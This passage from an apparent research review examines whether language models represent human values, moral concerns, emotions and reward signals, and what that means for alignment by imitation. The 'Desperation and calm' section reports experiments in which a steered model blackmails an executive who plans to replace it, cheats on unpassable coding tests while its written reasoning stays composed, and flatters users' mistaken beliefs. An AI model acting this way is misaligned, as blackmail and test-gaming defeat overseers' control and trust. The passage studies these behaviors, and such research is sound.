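These results show a match in outputs, and the prompts helped produce it. The prompts used Schwartz's own descriptions of the ten values that the questionnaire covers, so a model could produce the circle by matching questions to the description it was given. Without such prompts, most of the 106 models in *Do LLMs Have Values?* differed more from the most similar country than the two most different countries differed from each other. A model can evidently reproduce how people's values relate to one another without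 ranking those values as any human population does.

### Directions for moral concerns

Research on morals has mostly used Moral Foundations Theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on several partly separate concerns. The usual list is care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looked for these concerns in seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and in their fine-tuned versions. It averaged over roughly 200 short scenarios for each concern and included breaches of ordinary social convention as a control.

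They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern. In every base model, all five directions separated the relevant posts from control posts, though sometimes only slightly. The researchers report only that a relevant post scored above a control post more than 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. Fine-tuning had no consistent effect. It strengthened the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B and weakened all five in Qwen2.5-7B.

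Steering gave more regular results. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, answers to a moral questionnaire rose or fell steadily as the steering got stronger. In the four models where the researchers tried it, adding the ten sparse features most aligned with a direction usually worked at least as well as adding the direction itself. Steering also shifted answers about Schwartz's values and political ideology, in line with the known link between conservatism and concern for loyalty, authority and sanctity.

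*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines how six moral concerns relate to one another in three base models from the OLMo family. For each concern, a probe learned to separate 32 moral sentences from neutral sentences on the same topics. In the smallest model, the average cosine between the probe directions for two concerns was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, which means the concerns are distinct but overlap somewhat.

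The comparison sentences had a large effect on this number. Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions, for properties such as verb tense and formality, and gave each its own matched sentences. Their average cosine was 0.013, compared with 0.53 for a similar set of non-moral directions that all used the same neutral sentences. Reusing the same neutral sentences can by itself give directions a shared component, which matching removes.

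What remains in the moral directions may not be specifically moral. Care and fairness are both about how people should behave, while tense and formality have little to do with each other, so we would expect the moral directions to share more than those for tense and formality. Moral sentences also tend to be emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't control for that. A fairer comparison would use six related but non-moral topics.

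Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that concerns about individuals, such as care and fairness, will group apart from concerns that bind a community together. Reblitz-Richardson found no such grouping, but the test could not have given a significant result. Six concerns can be split into two equal groups in only ten ways, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10. Care paired most consistently with sanctity, perhaps because writers describe both as protecting something vulnerable. Abootorabi and colleagues found a small split of the kind the theory predicts in two other models, using a slightly different list of concerns. It is still unclear whether models reproduce this part of human moral structure.

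### Moral judgment or judgment in general

A direction or feature that responds to moral sentences might be detecting morality, any judgment of good and bad, or just the word "morally". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, November 2026) separated these possibilities in 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, half of them base models.

The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a few words, with one version better than the other. In one moral pair, for example, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. In pairs about other norms, someone greets or avoids the host of a party, or verifies or trusts a surprising statistic. Descriptive pairs, such as a good or bad harvest, involve no judgment of anyone's conduct. Five annotators, who didn't know the intended categories, rated the pairs, and 227 passed. Each phrase then appeared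 in a prompt ending in "is morally" or just "is". The researchers measured how much more probability the model gave to words like "acceptable" than to words like "wrong".

They focused on attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier words. To test a head, they ran the model on the worse phrase but copied in that head's output from the better one. Let $e_h$ be the resulting change in the model's answer. The head's share of the total effect is

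$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_{j} |e_j|}.$$

If one head changes the answer by 0.02 and the effects of all heads add up to 0.20, its share is 10%. In each model, Liga and colleagues had already used an older set of phrases to choose ten heads that seemed to handle morality. If those heads handle morality specifically, their combined share should be larger for moral pairs than for pairs about etiquette or evidence.

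The ten heads' share for moral pairs was no larger than their share for pairs about other norms. It was 1.00 times as large with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 times as large without it. The models did depend on these heads, since disabling them removed about a fifth of the preference for the better moral phrase and slightly more of the preference in pairs about other norms. It also removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable actions in scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. Without "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads had the same share for winning or losing a raffle, which doesn't involve judging anyone's conduct, as for pairs about other norms. The heads appear to evaluate whether something is good or bad, whatever the standard.

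Most of the supposedly moral sparse features responded to the word "morally". With that word in the prompt, they were 70 to 99% as active for descriptive phrases as for moral ones. Without it, their activity on moral phrases dropped to 1 to 33% of its previous level. The sparse autoencoders also captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so these results may miss moral information that the features don't represent.

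The models represented moral content. When asked which of five standards each phrase concerned, they gave the annotators' answer 81 to 92% of the time. Liga and colleagues also wrote 23 matched sets in which only the person at risk changes, such as driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt or one's own. In 90% of cases, a classifier trained on the models' activity identified the version that endangers someone else.

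This information had only a small effect on judgment. The researchers removed the direction for moral words, or replaced it with the direction for another standard, in eight models. In seven of them, this reduced the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11%. Other preferences fell less or not at all.

The earlier finding that models distinguish moral concerns from social conventions still holds under these controls. However, successful steering doesn't show that a model has specifically moral mechanisms, because in all 14 models a direction computed from pairs about other norms changed moral, non-moral and descriptive judgments alike. *Tracing Moral Foundations* chose its sparse features by contrast with social conventions, so they may be more specific to morality than most. When Liga and colleagues chose features by contrast with other norms, most of the resulting sets favored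 moral content. Reblitz-Richardson's shared component may partly represent good and bad in general, and testing that would require directions for etiquette or prudence.

It isn't clear whether this makes the models more or less like people, because psychologists disagree about whether moral judgment is a separate domain or one use of a general ability to evaluate conduct.

### Can word statistics explain the geometry?

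The main objection to all these results is that the geometry may reflect only which words people use together. People who write about helping friends often write about helping strangers, and less often about gaining power over others. A model that has learned this pattern will place benevolence near universalism and far from power. On Schwartz's account, the human circle gets its shape from conflicts between values, such as having to give up a promotion to look after a friend, and a text model has never faced such a conflict. The researchers on both moral foundations studies also attribute the structure they found to patterns in language.

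Several baselines rule out the simplest versions of this objection. When OLMo's weights were still random, the average cosine between moral concerns was 0.06. It rose to 0.34 within 5,000 training steps, so the shared component does not come from the architecture. Abootorabi and colleagues paraphrased every question and answer and still found the circle, so particular wordings are unlikely to be the cause. The directions Han and colleagues found in English also worked in Korean.

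But paraphrases and translations preserve meaning, so the same objection can be made about meanings that tend to occur together. Static word vectors, which did about as well as a language model on brain recordings, would be a stricter baseline. If they also reached a rank correlation of 0.5 on the same questions and answers, the circle would be evidence of little more than word associations.

Abootorabi and colleagues steered a model toward each of the 20 values in turn and measured the effect on the other 19, correcting for differences in how strong the directions were and how easily each value could be increased. With the averaged directions, steering toward one value tended to strengthen its neighbors on the circle and weaken its opposites. With the optimized directions, this pattern almost disappeared. The geometry of the averaged directions therefore predicts how steering toward one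 value will affect the others, which an incidental pattern in the model's activity wouldn't do.

Even so, word statistics could produce this effect. Benevolent people usually agree with statements about universalism, so a model that has learned how they write should also agree when steered toward benevolence. Steering shows that the model uses the structure, but not that the structure comes from anything besides patterns in text. The objection seems right about the structure's origin, but it is less damaging to claims about geometry and function, because people who had faced the conflicts wrote much of the text.

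A better test would use situations where word associations and actual tradeoffs predict different choices. Suppose the only way to protect a friend's job is to take control of a committee. Someone who cares about the friend should want that power, even though benevolence and power are on opposite sides of the circle. If steering a model toward benevolence made it more likely to take control in this case but less likely to seek power elsewhere, the model would be using more than the usual association between the words.

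### Knowing a value and using it

Most of these experiments measure ratings or the probabilities of evaluative words, so their results may not carry over to choices. When Liga and colleagues asked models to choose between the two versions of a phrase, labeled A and B, the ten heads mattered more than every random set in only about half of the models.

Using a value can also mean recognizing it in someone's choices and applying it to a new case. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in nine models. Each prompt described a user's past choices between AI assistants. In every example, a value appeared with a superficial feature, so either could explain the choices. The final question offered one assistant with the value and another with the feature, and asked which the user would choose.

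In one item, the user is choosing assistants for legal work. The user's preferred assistant always avoids causing harm and sends frequent updates. The rejected one corrects past mistakes and sends updates only when necessary. After four such choices, the model has to predict a new one:

- Assistant A avoids harming the legal team or its cases and interrupts only when necessary.
- Assistant B finds and fixes communication errors and sends frequent, detailed updates.

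A user who cares most about avoiding harm should choose A, and one who mainly likes frequent updates should choose B. Across all items, the models predicted the choice that fits the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The nine models ranged from 23% to 40%, and larger models did slightly worse overall. Giving them 40 examples rather than a handful made almost no difference. Explicitly telling them to follow the user's underlying values raised the average only to 33%, and asking them to write a rationale first lowered it to 25%.

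The models could recognize the values but had difficulty inferring them from the user's choices. When Ashkinaze and colleagues stated which value the user preferred, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time.

However, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model made a mistake. The examples fit both explanations perfectly, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, and they don't show that the user cares more about harm than about updates. A lawyer might well choose an assistant for its updates, and fixing communication errors is also a way to avoid harm. The researchers acknowledge that the choice based on the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. People were good at matching options to values, but the researchers had told them the values in advance, so these checks don't show how often people would infer the value themselves. The nine models also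 date from early 2025 or before.

The benchmark tests learning from examples in a prompt, with the model's weights fixed, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from training on such choices. Pre-training text rarely pairs a value with a style as perfectly as the benchmark does, since it includes polite people who steal and rude people who return wallets. A small fine-tuning set could pair them this way by accident. Ashkinaze and colleagues leave to future work whether fine-tuning can teach a model to follow the value.

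## Emotion and reward signals inside language models

In people, emotion and reward provide much of the motivation to act honestly. A passenger who thinks about keeping a wallet may feel guilty before touching the money, and Schwartz's definition of a value includes emotion. If imitation reproduces the structure behind human values, a model should contain something similar that turns its reading of a situation into a tendency to act. In 2026, researchers reported two candidates: a set of directions for emotion concepts and a small group of units that predict whether the model will succeed.

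### Directions for 171 emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released in 2025. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, a total of 205,200. For the topic of finding a wallet full of cash, for example, the model wrote 12 stories about a guilty finder and 12 about a greedy one. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through thoughts, actions and dialogue.

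The researchers then fed the stories back through the model. They averaged its activity at a layer about two-thirds of the way through, starting from each story's 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. If $\bar a_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, its raw direction is

$$v_e = \bar a_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} \bar a_j.$$

The raw directions sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion, so the researchers cleaned them. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text, found the main directions of variation $u_1, \dots, u_m$ that together explained half of the variance, and removed these from each emotion direction:

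$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_{i=1}^{m} (v_e \cdot u_i)\,u_i.$$

If a raw direction is (2, 1) and neutral text varies mainly along (0, 1), the cleaned direction is (2, 0).

The cleaned directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose varied. As the dose became dangerous, the model's activity rose along the "afraid" direction and fell along the "calm" one.

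### Valence, arousal and a baseline

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence, which is how pleasant they are, and arousal, which is how intense they are. Excitement and panic, for example, are both intense, but only excitement is pleasant. The two largest components of Claude's emotion directions, which account for 26% and 15% of the variance, roughly follow these dimensions. For 45 emotions that also appear in a human study, the first component correlated with people's valence ratings at 0.81, and the second with their arousal ratings at 0.66.

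Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and expect that a simple embedding model might show similar structure. Hollowell tested that idea in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), using the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. Hollowell had Claude write new stories to the same design, then compared Gemma's activity at a late layer with its static word vectors, which the network looks up before any layer runs.

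| Source of the emotion directions | Correlation with human valence | Correlation with human arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, late layer | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, static word vectors | 0.48 | 0.18 |

Word vectors alone recover much of the valence axis but little of the arousal axis, so the objection that word statistics explain the geometry is about half right here. But Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated, because the arousal axis matched human ratings only in later layers and only when the analysis included all 171 emotions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in two smaller open models, where valence correlations peaked at 0.76 and 0.83, while arousal correlations reached at most 0.45 and depended on which model had written the stories.

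Gemma's base model had learned only to continue text, so imitation is enough to produce this geometry. But the human data in the comparison are ratings, so the match shows that models and people organize emotion concepts in similar ways. It is not evidence about the racing heart or the hormones that accompany fear in a person.

### Making an activity more attractive

Emotion also affects what people choose. To look for the same effect in Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every possible pair. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

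Activity along the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity correlated with that activity's score at 0.71. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74. The researchers then steered the model as it read half of the activities and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an option rated $d$ points above another wins with probability

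$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}},$$

so those changes would turn an even choice into one the model makes 77% or 15% of the time. Across the 35 emotions tested, the more strongly an emotion had correlated with preference, the more steering with it changed preference (r = 0.85).

This is better evidence of matched function than a shift in questionnaire answers, because expecting something to be pleasant also makes people more likely to choose it. But the added vector was large, half as long as the model's typical activation vector at those layers. Steering also acted on the words that described the activity, so the model may have processed "format data into tables" as if the text had called it delightful. The model also only stated a preference and did not have to do what it chose.

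Other work gives some evidence that valence and choice are also linked in models other than Claude. Bianco and Shiller (2026) cite behavioral studies in which some models changed their choices when an option came with a description of pain or pleasure, sometimes more so when the stated intensity was higher. *AI Wellbeing* reports that several independent measures of what models find good or bad agree more closely in larger models, and that models try to end bad experiences when they can.

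### Desperation and calm

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to replace it and that the same executive is having an affair. In another, a coding task comes with tests that no honest solution can pass. Steering toward desperation increased both blackmail and cheating, and steering toward calm reduced both. In one version of the blackmail scenario, desperation raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72% and calm lowered it to zero, at a tenth of the steering strength used in the preference experiment. The researchers used an early version of the model here because the released version recognized the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anyone.

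The effects depended on the particular emotion as well as on whether it was pleasant. Steering toward happiness or sadness reduced blackmail. Moderate anger increased it, but extreme anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, so it lost its leverage. Steering toward happiness, love or calm made the model more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs, and steering away from these emotions made it harsher. The text didn't always reveal the steering, since a model steered toward desperation could cheat while its written reasoning stayed composed.

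People also cut corners when desperate and act against their own interests when furious. A skeptic can reply that characters in novels do the same, and that the model has learned how writers portray them. Sofroniew and colleagues accept much of this. They describe the directions as machinery for modeling characters, but point out that a chatbot acts by playing the character of an assistant, so this machinery helps determine what it does. They seem right about behavior, but it is harder to say whether the match with people goes beyond portrayal. Finding out would require testing the model for an effect of emotion that psychologists have measured but writers usually get wrong.

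### Whose emotion, and how long it lasts

Claude's emotion directions mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has just received terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. At the end of a frightened user's message, the directions reflect the emotion in that message, but by the last token before the reply, they reflect the emotion of the coming reply. Their activity at that token correlates with the reply's emotion at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, the directions track a character's emotions while Claude writes a story about that character, and may go back to tracking Claude's own when the story ends.

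The model also doesn't seem to have separate directions for its own emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of emotion directions for whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other person in the conversation. Both sets work the same way whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or an invented character. People can also imagine a stranger's fear, but they normally experience emotions from one point of view, and their own fear motivates them in a way that a stranger's fear doesn't have to.

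The researchers looked for a more lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues in which a character felt a certain emotion but hid it or talked about something else, and trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt. On new dialogues of the same types, the classifier was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the dialogues. The researchers therefore found no persistent emotional state of the assistant, though one could exist in a form that this kind of classifier misses.

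A transformer may not need a persistent mood, because at every token it can look back at the earlier text. If the user mentioned a death three pages ago, the model can retrieve that fact whenever it matters. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* cites a finding that Gemma 3 acts more and more frustrated and distressed as a user keeps rejecting its answers. This could be a mood, or the model could be reacting afresh each time to the rejections still in the text.

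This difference may matter for values. A passenger who keeps the wallet can feel guilt that lasts for days, intrudes on unrelated thoughts and leads her to hand it in at the station. Retrieval could lead a model to do the same only if something in its current task made the wallet relevant again. If a new conversation includes no record of the old one, the model has nothing about the wallet to retrieve.

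### What post-training changed

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion activity just before the reply in Claude's base model and in the finished model. Post-training increased activity for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and reduced it for "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". For instance, when a user called the model practically perfect, the base model's reply was flattered, while the finished model wrote that the praise made it uncomfortable. The changes in activity were similar for neutral and emotionally charged questions, with a correlation of 0.90.

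The base model's preferences among the 64 activities also closely resembled the finished model's, except that post-training made unsafe and misaligned activities less attractive. Pre-training therefore seems to have supplied the emotion concepts and much of their connection to preference, and post-training changed when they become active. However, the comparison used the same set of directions for both models, so it would have missed any new ones that post-training created.

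### Prediction errors in monkeys and in mathematics

We can use emotion directions to tell whether a model treats something as good or bad, but animals also need to learn what to expect. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes experiments in which monkeys saw a light and then got juice. At first, their dopamine cells fired more when the juice arrived. After training, the cells fired at the light instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed.

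The reward prediction error, $\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, reproduces this pattern. It is also called the temporal-difference error because it compares estimates made at successive times. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and $\gamma = 1$. Before training, the monkey expects nothing, so the juice gives an error of $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. After training, the light raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error at the light is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$. The error is then $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ if the juice arrives and $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ if it doesn't.

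Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for both the expected reward and the error in open models, mostly as they solved mathematics problems. The only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The value $\hat V(s_t)$ of a solution after paragraph $t$ is the chance that the model will go on to answer correctly, which the researchers estimated by having it finish the solution several times. The temporal-difference error for each paragraph is

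$$\delta_t = \gamma \hat V(s_t) - \hat V(s_{t-1}),$$

and after the last paragraph, the actual result replaces the estimate. Here is an invented solution, with $\gamma = 1$.

| Paragraph | Chance of a correct answer afterward | Error $\delta_t$ |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 | – |
| Restates the problem | 0.35 | +0.05 |
| Finds the key step | 0.80 | +0.45 |
| Drops a minus sign | 0.25 | −0.55 |
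| Gives the wrong answer | 0 | −0.25 |

The errors add up to −0.30, which is the gap between the result and what one would have expected at the start.

Xu and colleagues found "value neurons" by training a small network to predict success from one layer's activity, then removing the inputs it relied on least. Fewer than 1% of the layer's coordinates predicted success about as well as all of them. They found "dopamine neurons" the same way, using a network that predicts the errors. The names are analogies, and each "neuron" is one number in the vector that passes from layer to layer.

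The predictions are real but modest. The researchers measured the value neurons by AUC, the chance that a problem the model went on to solve scores higher than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the model had written anything, value neurons averaged 0.67 over four models and two tests, but question length alone averaged 0.62 and did better than the value neurons in the smallest model. By the end of an answer, the value neurons mostly scored above 0.8. For the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues kept only errors larger than 0.3, such as those at the key step and the dropped minus sign. The rank correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.28 across the layers of one model.

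Setting the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer to zero reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 75% to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer, while removing random neurons had little effect. Accuracy on factual questions changed by less than four points. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, because the chosen neurons might just be unusually active, or might change if the probe were trained on different solutions. A long derivation may also be easier to disrupt than a short factual answer. Raising or lowering the value estimate and checking whether the model becomes more careless or more cautious would give better evidence of what the neurons do, but the researchers leave that test for later work.

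### Being right and wanting to be right

These signals concern correctness because Xu and colleagues chose correctness as the reward. A model might estimate whether it will be correct without caring about the result, as a bored student can with an exam. Such an estimate is useful even to a model that only imitates, because people write differently after a blunder than after a breakthrough.

Xu and colleagues' theoretical motivation doesn't settle the matter. For an ideal reward-seeker that chooses with some randomness $\tau$,

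$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$. The model's probabilities would then contain information about value. But one can write any policy that gives every action some chance in this form by choosing a suitable $Q$, including the policy of the perverse passenger who hates handing in wallets. That is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

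An experiment could test whether the value neurons track correctness or the model's goal by asking a model to play a weak student and get the answer wrong on purpose. As the model works toward the planned mistake, the neurons' estimate should rise if they track the goal and fall if they track correctness.

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, come closer to testing goals. They trained models to move through mazes of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. Reaching a ruler earned reward, a card index earned punishment, and a receipt was neutral. The researchers then extracted one direction for rewarded moves and another for punished ones, and found that the two were nearly opposite. Steering toward punishment made models describe themselves more negatively, doubt themselves, refuse requests and backtrack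 excessively on tasks unrelated to mazes. The effects remained when the researchers swapped which emoji earned reward.

They interpret the axis as an estimate of how well things are going for the system's goals. The axis also distinguished correct from incorrect answers to math and general knowledge questions, even among answers given with similar confidence. But in *How's it going?*, a summary of the work and a discussion with readers, Han describes an unclear result on whether the trained models favor the ruler outside the maze, but thinks they don't. An axis like this could register success at almost any goal, so finding one doesn't tell us which goals a model has.

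### Learned before the reward

The maze axis existed before maze training, since steering with it had the same kinds of effect on models that had never seen the maze, including one with only pre-training. Millidge left open whether reinforcement learning attaches reward to existing concepts or builds new ones. This result favors existing concepts, at least for a small task. The effects also largely remained when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so training can recruit the axis without a reward signal.

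Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing a base model with two versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. They measured overlap as the number of value neurons two models share divided by the number that appear in either. For the top 1% of neurons, the base model's overlap with the two trained versions was 0.28 and 0.29, compared with 0.005 by chance, so each trained version kept about 45% of the base model's top value neurons. These neurons might also overlap if they were simply highly active ones, but the result does not support the idea that reinforcement learning created the signal.

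### How far function and origin match

The emotion directions share some of the functions of human emotion. They respond to what a situation means, and they change preferences and actions in ways a psychologist would recognize. As far as anyone has found, they lack a lasting state specific to the assistant. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, still describes it as debatable whether emotional computation in a language model can teach us about biological brains.

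None of these studies has linked the emotions to values. To test for a link, researchers could have a model decide what to do with a found wallet and check whether activity along the "guilty" direction rises as it considers keeping the money. They could then suppress that direction. If the model began to keep wallets while still describing honesty as important, guilt would be connecting the value to the act, as it seems to in many people.

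The match is weaker for the reward signals. In the standard theory of animal learning, a prediction error changes the estimate that produced it. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Phasic Dopamine Drives Conditioned Responding Beyond Its Role in Learning* that dopamine also drives behavior directly. No one has shown that a language model's dopamine neurons update anything while it answers. Xu and colleagues used their signal to choose among four possible next paragraphs, which raised average accuracy to 72%, from 66% for choosing at random, but a separate search program made those choices. Like Centaur's predictions of activity in reward regions, this result shows that the model contains useful information, but not that it uses that information as a brain would.

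The biological side of the comparison isn't settled either. The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* reports that new evidence for temporal-difference learning doesn't fully rule out a rival theory, in which dopamine cells signal whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one.

Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model's emotion concepts to the theory of constructed emotion, in which learned, cultural concepts play a large part in human feeling. On that theory, emotions in people and emotion concepts in the model have partly similar origins. But people also have bodies and, on Byrnes's account, innate circuits that reward them before they know any words. The language models seem to have learned from human writing what it is like for things to go well or badly, and reinforcement learning later made use of that.

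## What this means for alignment by imitation

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want them to pursue. One proposed solution is to train a system to imitate a trusted person, on the grounds that a good enough copy of a decent person will behave decently.

### The case for copying a person

The argument starts from the premise that an aligned AI must represent a person in enough detail to capture their values, and must care about those values, meaning that they reliably govern what it does. Designers have trouble getting the caring exactly right. Imitation seems to avoid this problem, because training builds a model of the person, the values are part of that model, and running it produces the choices the person would make. Supporters add that any other method also has to model people's preferences. Once developers had a faithful copy, they could run it faster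 than a human thinks and have it work on the rest of the alignment problem.

The argument depends on several premises:

- The model contains the person's values as well as the behavior they led to in the training data.
- Running the model is enough to make the system act on those values.
- The model stays faithful in new situations and as it continues to learn.
- Training doesn't also produce some other goal-directed process inside the network.
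- The copy is capable enough to be useful, or developers can make it so without spoiling it.

Supporters admit that faithfulness is hard to achieve, but expect ordinary engineering and theory to achieve it. The claim about other methods seems too strong, since a robot could learn that you want lost wallets returned without being able to reproduce how you behave when you are tired or short of money. Language models also copy millions of writers, including thieves, so someone still has to choose whose values the system acts on.

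People who favor imitation may have any of three reasons in mind, and each needs a different kind of match.

| Reason | Claim | Match it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close | The copy rarely does anything the demonstrator would be very unlikely to do | Outputs, including in new situations |
| Copied values | The copy contains the demonstrator's values and acts on them | Function |
| Head start | The copy learns human concepts, which make later value training easier | Geometry |

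### Staying close to the demonstrator

An ordinary clone's errors can compound. If it makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in familiar situations, it can average up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. For example, a clone that makes one mistake every 10,000 steps in familiar situations could average as many as one mistake per 100-step run.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It starts with a list of candidate policies for the demonstrator, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts. A candidate counts as serious if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every likelier candidate. After history $h$, the imitator gives each action $a$ the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives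 it:

$$\pi^{i}(a \mid h) = \min_{\pi' \text{ serious}} \pi'(a \mid h).$$

These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator lets the demonstrator decide. Here is an invented case with two serious candidates for the passenger who finds a wallet.

| Action | Candidate A | Candidate B | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in the wallet | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
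| Keep it | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leave it on the seat | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ask the passenger | – | – | 0.20 |

If either candidate gave keeping the wallet a probability of zero, the imitator would never keep it on its own initiative.

Cohen and colleagues tried the method in a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator chooses restaurant features for three clients, each of whom quits if the recommendations clearly stop following the pattern they want. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

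Requests for help also provably become rarer over time. If the demonstrator's true policy has prior weight $w$, it stays among the serious candidates forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. As long as it does, any event that is unlikely enough when the demonstrator acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts, so designers don't need to list the dangerous events in advance.

However, the bound is extremely loose. In an easy case with two actions, 100 steps, $w = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the theorem's limit on an event's probability under the imitator falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about 1 in $10^{460}$. The theorem shows that a guarantee of this kind is possible, but doesn't give a usable safety margin. The researchers don't know whether they can improve the bound.

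The proof also assumes that one candidate reproduces the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many settings. The designer must set $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing $w$. The world must respond to an action in the same way whoever takes it, so the guarantee would fail if, for example, a station clerk treated a robot differently from a person because he distrusts robots. And the demonstrator must remain available to answer questions. A language model can't ask the writer what comes next during pre-training, so the theorem has little bearing on today's chatbots.

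Still, of these reasons, staying close to human behavior depends least on what happens inside a network. An accurate imitator of the perverse passenger, who hates handing in wallets but does so 88% of the time, would also hand them in 88% of the time, though the drawback is that it would keep the other 12%. Its motives would matter only in situations outside the conditions of the proof.

### Whether values come with the behavior

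Byrnes argues against relying on imitation, starting from why people copy each other. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he observes that you are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone you admire does it, and less likely if someone you despise does. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text by either kind of person, without giving it the reward system behind human imitation.

Byrnes also describes an observer watching a man named Ahmed wait in line for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants, that waiting gets him ice cream and that nobody minds. This gives the observer no reason to join the line unless they already like ice cream. Most people feel some pull to fit in, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. Without such drives, an observer could understand other people's wishes perfectly and use that knowledge only to manipulate them, much as hunters predict the movements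 of animals they intend to kill.

This objection is weaker against a pre-trained language model, because pre-training doesn't keep facts separate from desires as the observer does. Byrnes therefore thinks current language models are mostly as nice as they seem. When people in text written by humans act kindly, they usually aren't preparing to betray someone, and a model that copies the text learns that tendency.

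So Byrnes accepts a limited form of the claim about copied values, but he questions whether they would last as the system keeps learning without a steering part to maintain them. The experiments on emotion directions fit this kind of partial match, because the directions affect choices but nobody has shown that they sustain an aim such as honesty.

### A head start in learning values

Even if imitation doesn't make a model care about human values, it might make those values easier to teach. A learner that groups actions as people do should be able to generalize correctly from a few examples.

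Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. They asked 200 people to rate how similar the actions were and another 200 to score them from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, honesty, loyalty and difficulty. They obtained similarity scores for the same actions from 20 language and embedding models. They measured each model's human likeness as the rank correlation between its similarity scores and people's over all 1,225 pairs of actions. The correlation ranged from 0.06 for an older embedding model to 0.40 for GPT-4.

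A simple learner then used each set of similarities as its fixed representation. In every round, the learner saw ten actions, chose one and received a reward close to that action's average human score. After it had spent 1,000 rounds learning about 25 of the actions, the researchers tested it on the other 25 without further feedback. An action scoring below 50 counted as bad.

The theory behind the experiment shows why similarity matters. For a learner of this kind, the predicted scores of new actions are

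$$\hat y = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y,$$

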